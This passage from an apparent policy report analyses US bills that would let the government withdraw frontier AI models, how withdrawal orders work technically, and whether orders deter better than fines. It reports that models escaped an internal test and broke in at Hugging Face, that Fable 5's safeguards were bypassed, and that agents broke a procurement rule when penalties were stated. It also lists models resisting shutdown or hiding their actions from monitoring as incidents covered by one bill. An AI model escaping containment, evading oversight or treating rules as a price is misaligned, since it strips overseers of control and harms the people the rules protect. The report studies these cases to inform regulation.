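The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would ban a release only if the developer did not cooperate, so a developer that took part in the tests could release its model even if the department found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The department would report the risks to the developer and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

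Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called this a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation. The concern is reasonable, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and lets the department request whatever is "necessary to carry out the program". An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for material. A developer that released its model without waiting would risk a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and the bill gives it no special route of appeal.

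Under Warner's bill, the Attorney General must give an offending developer seven days to withdraw its model and give the NSA access to it before imposing a fine. The bill doesn't let anyone order the withdrawal, so a developer could refuse and be fined instead. At the minimum rate, it would owe $36.5 million after a year, which a large company might simply pay. Developers also don't have to follow the NSA's advice after testing.

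Both bills target noncompliance, so a developer can avoid the sanction by cooperating. Neither bill could stop a cooperative developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### A shutdown after an incident

The Kill Switch Act would first require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, saying no law guarantees that companies can do this when a system escapes human control.

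The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model resisting a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The response must be proportionate, but the bill sets no end date and does not require the Secretary to give the developer written reasons. The order stays in force if the developer petitions for reconsideration, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

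The bill is stronger on verification. The developer must confirm that it has followed the order, and the department must then check compliance through an audit, technical data or an inspection, rather than rely on a sworn statement as in the Everalbum case. The developer must also preserve the model's weights so that investigators can study the fault and the company can restore the model if the order was a mistake.

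### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

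The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step, with a written explanation, if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

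A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must set out the facts and reasons in a written finding and issue a final order. The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

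The order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless exempted, later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. This default would prevent a developer from evading the order by distilling the banned model into a new one.

Judicial review is the bill's weak point, because no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary could ban a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The bill limits this abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

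The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself and to the Secretary's authority under it. It does not clearly cover a developer's claim that the Secretary issued an order to punish its speech, as the California court found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Judges usually require very clear wording before they conclude that Congress has barred courts from hearing a constitutional claim, so a court might hear the developer's claim anyway.

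The FRONTIER Act deals with ordinary noncompliance separately. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo annual audits. All frontier developers would have to report serious incidents. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day and an injunction for breaches of these duties. California's SB 53 does not provide for injunctions.

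### How the bills would have applied in June and July 2026

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills, the June bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would not have let the government stop the deployment as long as Anthropic had cooperated with testing. The Kill Switch Act probably would not have allowed it either, because the incidents it lists involve a model acting against its developer's intentions, and a user getting past a filter does not obviously qualify.

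Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to claim that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have been difficult if the bypass revealed only minor software flaws, as Anthropic said. He could still have acted the same evening, but he would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The ban lasted only eighteen days, so a court probably would not have intervened before it ended.

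The Act also tries to prevent officials from using other laws to avoid these safeguards. Its procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. But the clause does not apply if officials cite a smaller danger. Lutnick could have said that Fable 5 posed a military-intelligence risk short of catastrophe and used export controls again, without a hearing or an expiry date. Developers would thus have less protection when the danger was more doubtful than when it was greatest. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to all safety and security grounds.

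The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover that incident. The models were taking part in an internal test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

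The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, but the Secretary would have had to show that the escape signalled a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes the related criticism that the government would see a lot, since three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report need not involve harm, but could act only on large events. This is partly addressed by the attorneys general's power to seek an injunction if a developer broke its own framework, but they could not do so if the developer followed the framework and it proved inadequate. In August, Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

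### The Senate talks and later proposals

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

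The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and that choice would largely determine what evidence could justify a block. No reported terms covered how long a block would last or what a company would owe for defying it. The draft seems closer to a licensing system than the FRONTIER Act does, because a general power to block unsafe releases need not be limited to emergencies.

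In late September, Cruz blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. House members proposed further plans in November, including one that would let officials order corrections. That power could be more useful than the power to stop models, since most faults do not justify taking a model away from all its users.

### Should the government have this power at all?

Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Hawley made a more modest case in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted a more formal process for it.

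The FRONTIER Act partly follows Amodei's June proposal for a blocking power that depends on outside assessors and guards against favouritism. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, which must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could also act without an assessor's finding, or ignore one. Amodei's version would protect developers better against a hostile official, but it would leave the government unable to act on a danger the assessor had missed.

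President Trump opposed new restrictions. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that developers could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The administration preferred a voluntary accord, which it reached with the companies in September.

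The parties to a voluntary accord can agree on testing in weeks and revise the terms as models change, while Congress may take years to correct a badly written statute. However, a company can leave an accord when compliance becomes expensive. An accord also cannot take away the Commerce Department's export-control powers, so developers remain exposed to another sudden order. Trump is right that the government can already stop a model, at least in practice, but the case for a statute is stronger because that power has no clear standard and its legal basis is untested.

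Johnson's argument about China is stronger against a moratorium on all development than against a temporary order on one dangerous model. Sudden orders can also harm American companies. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported warnings from policy experts that ad hoc executive action could undermine US leadership in AI. Customers may hesitate to build on a model that could be withdrawn without warning, and a published standard would give them some idea of that risk.

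### Arbitrary orders, captured assessors and delay

The June order gave critics an example of the arbitrary use they feared. Sen. Warner's office (2026) complained that the administration had negotiated the models' return out of public view. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring written findings, publication of final orders, and notice to Congress within three days. But the Secretary may pick the hearing officer, and the President can fire the Secretary at will. An independent hearing officer would give the developer a fairer chance without slowing the first order.

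Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the industry they supervise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its own assessor, and the assessor may hesitate to call the developer's model dangerous for fear of losing a client. The bill requires assessors to be free of conflicts of interest, lets the Commerce Department demand extra assessments, and orders an annual review of the assessors' independence.

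The bill's immunity clause may undo some of this. It would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, but it does not clearly protect them if a developer sues over a false alarm. An assessor who is unsure about a risk would therefore have a legal reason to stay silent, even though the bill requires assessors to report imminent risks. Extending the immunity to alarms raised in good faith would correct this imbalance.

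The bills also assign the work to different agencies. Trahan said her bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department "where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security apparatus. Warner's bill would give the testing to the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks but can tell the public less about what it finds.

The objection about delay is strongest against the two bills that require access before release. Twenty-one days is a modest wait for a model that took months to train, but it could be harmful if the model fixes a security flaw in its predecessor, so an exception for urgent safety updates would help. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts avoid routine delay because most releases would need no approval, but officials would have to spot the dangerous ones themselves or rely on developers and assessors to report them.

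### Prospects in the new Congress

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. In mid-September, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. Thune was unsure whether his own draft would gain support.

People who otherwise want stricter rules have divided over state preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

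The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, including much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would preserve generally applicable laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements.

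Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats take over the majority that month, and the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies in the coming year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Investigations need only a majority in one chamber, but a new power to stop deployments would need Trump's signature or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

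## What a withdrawal order can and cannot reach

A government order to withdraw a model from the market, under any law, works only where the developer, or a company the developer can instruct, controls access to the model. For a hosted model, the order reaches nearly every customer. It may change very little if the developer has published the model's weights or uses the model only internally.

### Switching off a hosted model

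People use a hosted model through the developer's app or API, which sends each request to a server with the model's name. To withdraw the model, the developer sets its servers to refuse requests for that name. The weights stay where they are, so the developer can restore the model later. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding when a released model proves dangerous, also lists harsher options, such as cutting power to the machines or destroying the model.

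In June 2026, Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Eastern Time, about three and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, he got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Refusing requests for one model is technically simple, so Anthropic probably spent much of the evening deciding how to comply.

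The shutdown was also easier because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about the chatbot Tay and the science model Galactica. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. A model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be much harder to remove.

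### Cloud companies, products and agents

Many businesses get AI models through cloud companies, which normally announce a model's retirement long in advance. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date and promises a "legacy" period of at least six months. In June 2026, however, customers had a few hours' notice.

The cut-off also affected products built on the model. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on launch day. On June 12 it suspended the model throughout Copilot, including in the phone apps and the plug-ins for other companies' programming tools, but kept the other Claude models available.

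Some businesses use a gateway, a service that passes requests to several model suppliers. A gateway has to close every route to a withdrawn model. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* gives an example, though the company attributed the suspension to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, not a government order. LLM Gateway removed the model from both its Anthropic and Amazon routes, returned an error to anyone who requested it by name, and made its automatic model selection skip it.

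Customers may not know which of their own programs use the model. A program may request a supplier's latest model without naming it, or switch to a backup model when its primary one fails. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised companies to check for both.

The cut-off is most disruptive for agents in the middle of a task. An agent sends the model a long series of requests, each building on the results of the last. Amazon advertises Fable 5 as able to work alone for days. When a request fails, the agent may stop mid-task. If it stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, for example, someone has to work out which records it has moved. The agent's designers can limit the damage by having it save its progress and undo unfinished changes.

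An older model may keep the agent running but do the job badly. ServeTheHome, a technology site, reported that the June shutdown halted one of its software projects because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might also have to test the substitute, or check its promises to customers, before switching.

Restoring the model took longer for some customers than for others. Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back on its own services on July 1, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post copied by TraeAI (2026). Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tested three of Amazon's routes to the model on July 1. Its report, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), found that one route worked, another returned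 errors, and the third did not recognise the model. A business using either of the failed routes would have had to change its software or wait.

### Blocks that stop at a border

An order from the EU or a single country usually leaves the model available elsewhere, so the developer has to tell customers apart by location. A VPN can hide a user's location, as many Italians evidently knew when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that a person with lawful access can also forward the model's answers to someone without it. The developer has almost no way to detect this.

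Cloud services create another gap, because a customer can use a data centre on a different continent. Classmethod, for example, reached Fable 5 through servers in the eastern United States. If the European Commission ordered a withdrawal and Amazon removed the model only from its European data centres, a company in Paris might still be able to reach it through the American ones. The developer would have to get its cloud partners to refuse the model to customers in the EU, wherever the servers were.

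A developer under a withdrawal order could require resellers and product makers to accept a contract term excluding use in the EU. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the AI Act to put the same exclusion in their contracts.

As in Italy, a block that many individuals get around can still put commercial pressure on the developer. A bank is unlikely to breach its contract by running its customer service through a VPN, so the developer would lose most of its large European customers.

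### Copies of open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for such models. A developer can take down its download page, but anyone who has saved the weights can keep running the model, share it, remove its safeguards or train a new model from it. The developer usually does not know who these people are. The most it can do is publish a warning and a corrected version, which users are free to ignore.

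An order could still reduce ordinary use. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so many customers pay a hosting company to run them. If hosting companies stopped offering the model, those customers would lose access, though people with their own hardware could still run it. However, under Article 93 the Commission can address a request only to the model's provider. To act against hosting companies, a government would need another power, such as the power of national authorities in the EU to withdraw an AI system.

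The provider may also be out of reach. Cerqueira Da Costa (*Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, 2026) argues that developers based outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring its rules on open-source AI. This claim is too strong for a company with European offices or revenue, but about right for one that has neither and gives its model away.

Open-weight models can also make withdrawing a hosted model less useful. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the June bypass. If those tests are right, an attacker could download most of what the order took away. This would not be true of an ability that only the newest hosted models had.

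A hosted model can become an open-weight one if its weights leak. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which a company's most powerful model leaks and people use it to break the safeguards on another company's model. A government that wants the ability to withdraw hosted models therefore has an interest in how well developers protect the weights before anything goes wrong.

### Models used only inside the company

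OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face resulted from an internal test. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an unreleased research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. An order to stop selling OpenAI's models would not have affected that model, because nobody outside the company could buy it.

Developers often use a model themselves for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, such as the ability to change the company's code or start training runs.

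Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover most internal models, even though those rules apply once a provider places a model on the market. The Act also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful, and adding them makes it part of a system. On this reading, the model is legally on the market once the company puts that system into service, even though nobody can buy it.

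The best objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil concludes that the Act generally does not cover models used only internally. A developer might struggle to meet the recital's conditions if the model writes much of the code for its products, but a model used only in experiments could qualify.

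Geography is another obstacle, because the Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union". An internal model that engineers in Dublin use every day would be more likely to fall under the Act than one that only researchers in California can use. Pistillo also considers a rule that covers systems whose output is used in the EU, but Article 93 concerns models rather than systems.

Besides the exemption for testing before release, the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly, as excluding research meant to improve a product. Even on that reading, a model still under evaluation would probably fall outside the Act. OpenAI's position would be weaker if its staff were already using the research model for other work.

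Pistillo's argument is therefore fairly strong for a model that employees in the EU already use, but weak for one that an American laboratory is still testing. Even where the argument succeeds, withdrawal is an awkward remedy because the developer is not supplying the model to anyone. Requiring mitigation, such as a stricter sandbox, would make more sense.

The Commission would first have to know about the model. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or how companies use them, whereas American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Incident reports may not provide this information. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Companies also retrain internal models without pausing for a public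 release, so an order naming one version could soon be out of date.

American law covers internal use of models unevenly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper criticise it for not defining when a company uses a model "extensively". They also note that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could be enforced only against models released outside the company. Lutnick's June order affected work inside Anthropic, but only by its foreign employees.

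### Preparing to withdraw a model

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare several measures milder than a shutdown. A developer can block particular users, limit how many requests they send, remove a function or forbid certain uses. It can also keep a list of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. The US government took a similar approach when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

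A staged release makes a later withdrawal easier, because the developer starts with a few vetted users and can find faults before many people rely on the model. Mondaq reports that EU guidance on systemic risk suggests staged release, API-only access and restrictions on publishing model weights. Developers have to decide on any such restrictions before they release the weights, because they cannot take them back afterwards.

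A developer also needs an older model to fall back on, and should check that it does not have the same fault. Opus 4.8 was another model that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the bypass. Switching to it complied with the order and kept customers working, but would have done little to reduce the risk if the abilities shown in those tests were dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may also need to withdraw earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to them solves the problem.

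Hospitals, energy companies and similar customers need a fallback when a model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on one with them in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They recommend writing the right to withdraw a model into contracts, contacting these customers first in an emergency, and training employees on the plan. They also want developers to decide who can order a shutdown and what evidence should trigger one.

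Developers' commitments in 2026 cover some of this. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they respond to critical safety incidents and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. As Pistillo explains, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Because the promise includes use, it could require a company to stop using a model internally, though the company makes the initial judgement itself.

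Anthropic went further on emergencies in its June 30 post. It promised a team to monitor reports of safeguard bypasses around the clock. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers were using to cripple a power grid, it would start adding safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It proposed rating each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use.

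Anthropic has since extended its control over resellers. AWS (2026) announced in September that Fable 5.1 was a "Covered Model", which means Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a customer buys it. In its June post, however, Anthropic did not promise to rehearse a withdrawal or give customers notice of one.

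## Whether these orders deter better than fines

A withdrawal order can take a hosted model offline within hours, but by then the breach has usually happened. The threat of an order deters a breach only if it influences managers earlier, such as when they decide whether to finish safety tests before a release. No study has measured whether fines or orders have this effect on frontier developers, so arguments about which deters better rest on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

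### Probability times cost

The usual starting point is *Crime and punishment* by the economist Gary Becker (1968), which treats law enforcement as a choice about how much to spend on catching offenders, how severely to punish them, and in what form. On this view, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the cost of the sanction multiplied by the probability of incurring it.

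Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fifth of it from the EU. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about 55 days of the developer's EU revenue. A $1 million penalty, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would be about ten minutes of the developer's worldwide revenue. Withdrawing all its models from the EU for 180 days would cost the developer about $4.9 billion in revenue.

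The withdrawal costs over three times as much as the EU fine, but the developer also considers how likely each one is. If it expects a 50% chance of the fine and a 5% chance of the withdrawal, the expected costs are $750 million and about $247 million, so the fine deters more. The chance of withdrawal would have to reach about 15% for the expected costs to be equal.

These probabilities are illustrative, and different assumptions could easily reverse the result. A worldwide withdrawal of the same length would cost about $24.7 billion, so even a 5% chance of one would outweigh the fine.

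*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for India's data-protection law. A company can save 100 million rupees a year by neglecting its safeguards, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another billion in damage to its reputation. It should comply if it has more than about a 3% chance of being caught after a data breach. The book concludes that a regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the penalty.

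That conclusion depends on compliance costing much less than the fine. The Indian fine is 25 times the yearly cost of the safeguards, but compliance may cost a frontier developer much more if it has to delay a release. In the first example, a 50% chance of the maximum fine would deter only breaches worth less than $750 million, about five and a half days of the developer's worldwide revenue.

A sanction also deters a breach only to the extent that compliance makes the sanction less likely. Preventive orders need no breach, so compliance may make them only slightly less likely. If the developer expects a 5% chance of withdrawal when it breaks the rules and a 3% chance when it obeys them, compliance reduces its expected loss by only about $99 million. A developer that complies faces no fine for a breach unless the regulator makes a mistake.

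Multiplying probability by cost also assumes that companies treat a small chance of a large loss the same as a large chance of a small one. There is little evidence that they do. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that earlier studies of regulatory compliance had estimated the effects of a penalty's likelihood and severity separately but had not formally compared them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects overconfidence to be common in the young AI industry. Overconfident founders would probably ignore a 5% risk more readily than a 50% one.

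### What a withdrawal costs the developer

Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because a developer that stops serving customers needs less computing power. If serving them costs 40% of revenue, the 180-day withdrawal reduces profit by about $3 billion, and the expected cost falls to $148 million. When computing power is scarce, the developer can also use the idle machines to train its next model or serve customers elsewhere. If the order covers only one model, many customers will switch to another from the same developer, as Anthropic's customers could in June 2026.

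On the other hand, some customers may never come back. If a tenth of the developer's EU business moved permanently to a rival, the developer would lose another $1 billion in revenue every year. A long withdrawal might also scare off investors and customers in other markets.

The best argument for orders is that frontier developers care more about time than money. Trout describes a race for market share in which investors pay for what a company might become. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, roughly 75 times its 2024 revenue. Such a company can raise more money after a fine, but it cannot recover six months in which competitors signed up its customers.

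However, the race also increases the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model 30 days earlier but carries a 5% chance of a 180-day withdrawal. The expected delay is nine days, so a developer that cared only about time would skip the test.

A withdrawal also leaves the developer free to train its next model, so the developer loses customers and revenue but not necessarily its technical lead. An order to delete a model or halt a training run would set its research back more directly.

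Orders can also take effect much sooner than fines. If the developer can earn 15% a year on its money and expects to pay the $1.5 billion fine three years after the breach, the fine is equivalent to paying about $990 million at the time of the breach. Its expected cost then drops from $750 million to about $490 million, which is still more than the expected cost of the unlikely withdrawal.

### Paying to break the rule

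Companies may treat a fine as a price. The Macrory review raised this worry about British businesses, and a stated penalty encourages managers to compare it with the cost of obeying. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) observed the effect in AI agents choosing suppliers for a company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for large purchases, and these charged nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Stating a penalty could lead an agent to weigh it against the savings and break the rule. But the twelve models varied widely, and some obeyed regardless of the rule's wording. This is slim evidence about companies, because their managers have careers and reputations to protect.

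In the EU, the developer in the example could refuse to withdraw its models and risk another $1.5 billion fine, even though an order is supposed to prevent a company from paying to continue. If the developer expected only one such fine, a 5% chance of a withdrawal request would have an expected cost of at most $75 million, a tenth of the expected cost of the ordinary fine.

A developer can't defy American orders as easily as EU ones by paying a penalty. Someone who defies a California injunction can go to jail, and Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in his June letter to Anthropic. Orders therefore have a real advantage over fines in the United States, but that advantage is doubtful in the EU, at least for a developer willing to defy the Commission openly.

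### Harm greater than a company's assets

A company that causes a disaster may be unable to pay for the harm, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the company can lose only what it owns. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, or spend too little on safety.

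The same could happen with an AI model. Say a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard costing $150 million would halve that chance. Society should want the safeguard, because it cuts the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss falls by only $100 million (1% of $10 billion), and it does not buy the safeguard.

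Shavell showed that the problem is smaller when a company has to pay only if it was careless. If the developer in the example owes nothing once it has installed the safeguard, installing it removes the whole 2% risk of losing $10 billion. That is worth $200 million, so the developer spends the $150 million. Fines for noncompliance work similarly, as long as the rules are clear enough for a developer to know that it has complied.

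Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Based on 2025 finances, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon obviously could, but that many start-ups probably could not. The largest start-ups have grown enormously since then. Trout had earlier presented developers' inability to pay damages as the industry's main problem, but concluded in this article that other pressures, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much. One reason was that Trout doubted Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

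The largest developers could afford fines above the legal maximum. Once a breach is bad enough to earn that maximum, making it worse does not increase the fine. The loss from a withdrawal order has no such cap, because it grows with each day the model stays off the market.

The difference between fines and market exclusion is greatest for companies with little revenue but high valuations. By Trout's figures, investors valued xAI at $80 billion in early 2025, when its revenue was about $100 million a year. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so xAI's maximum fine would have been €15 million, or about 0.02% of its value. Exclusion from a major market would have threatened far more of that value, because it depended on future sales. But the threat of exclusion does little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway.

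Besides issuing orders, regulators could address the judgment-proof problem by requiring companies to own enough assets or buy insurance before doing something dangerous. Shavell (2005) examined such rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. They can keep out smaller firms that would have operated safely. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, but less careful if it cannot.

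### Threats too harsh to carry out

A severe sanction deters little if the target thinks the regulator would never use it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or revoke a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only for extraordinary offences, and a station has little reason to fear it for ordinary ones. The book describes the same problem in criminal law, where jurors will not convict a rapist if the sentence is death and they consider that excessive.

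A frontier developer that publishes a poor summary of its training data can likewise reason that the European Commission is very unlikely to withdraw its model over the summary. The threat of withdrawal is more believable if the model has helped someone attack a power grid.

A withdrawal also harms users by taking away a useful product, as the Italian ban on ChatGPT did, whereas a fine only transfers money from the company to the state. If EU customers would have paid $4.9 billion for models worth $7 billion to them, they lose up to $2.1 billion in value during the 180 days. The developer does not bear this loss, so the loss does not add to deterrence.

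When users can switch to a comparable model, a withdrawal harms them less and gives the developer more reason to fear that they will stay with the rival. Withdrawal is therefore a more attractive sanction when the model has close competitors than when it is uniquely capable, which may be when a regulator is most worried about it.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose combining severe and mild sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator first tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that it can suspend the company's licence or shut a plant temporarily, then revoke the licence permanently. The sanctions form a pyramid because most cases end at the bottom. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

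With enough steps, the regulator always has a response that fits the offence, so it does not have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing. The steps also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that a company may gain by refusing to comply at first, even when complying would be worth it, because it can negotiate easier terms or at least delay the expense. Rising penalties give it less reason to hold out.

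The pyramid changes the earlier calculation because the chance of withdrawal may be only 5% when the developer first breaks a rule, but perhaps 40% once it has ignored a fine and a request to add safeguards. Continued defiance would then have an expected cost of about $2 billion. The power to withdraw a model might therefore deter few first breaches, yet still give developers a strong reason to accept the milder measures. For this reason, Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls lesser sanctions crucial even for a regulator that has a severe one.

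The European Commission can escalate its sanctions in reasonable steps, but the last step is weak because a developer that refuses to withdraw a model risks only another fine. By contrast, the Commerce Department issued a severe order in June 2026, but export-control law gave it no intermediate sanction that suited a flawed safeguard.

Evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group that had enormous powers but rarely or never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. These agencies also rarely prosecuted anyone and relied mostly on persuasion. This pattern would appear if companies complied because they feared the last resort, as the theory predicts, but also if the agencies were timid or too close to their industries. Ayres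 and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals.

### Fines and orders against American paper mills

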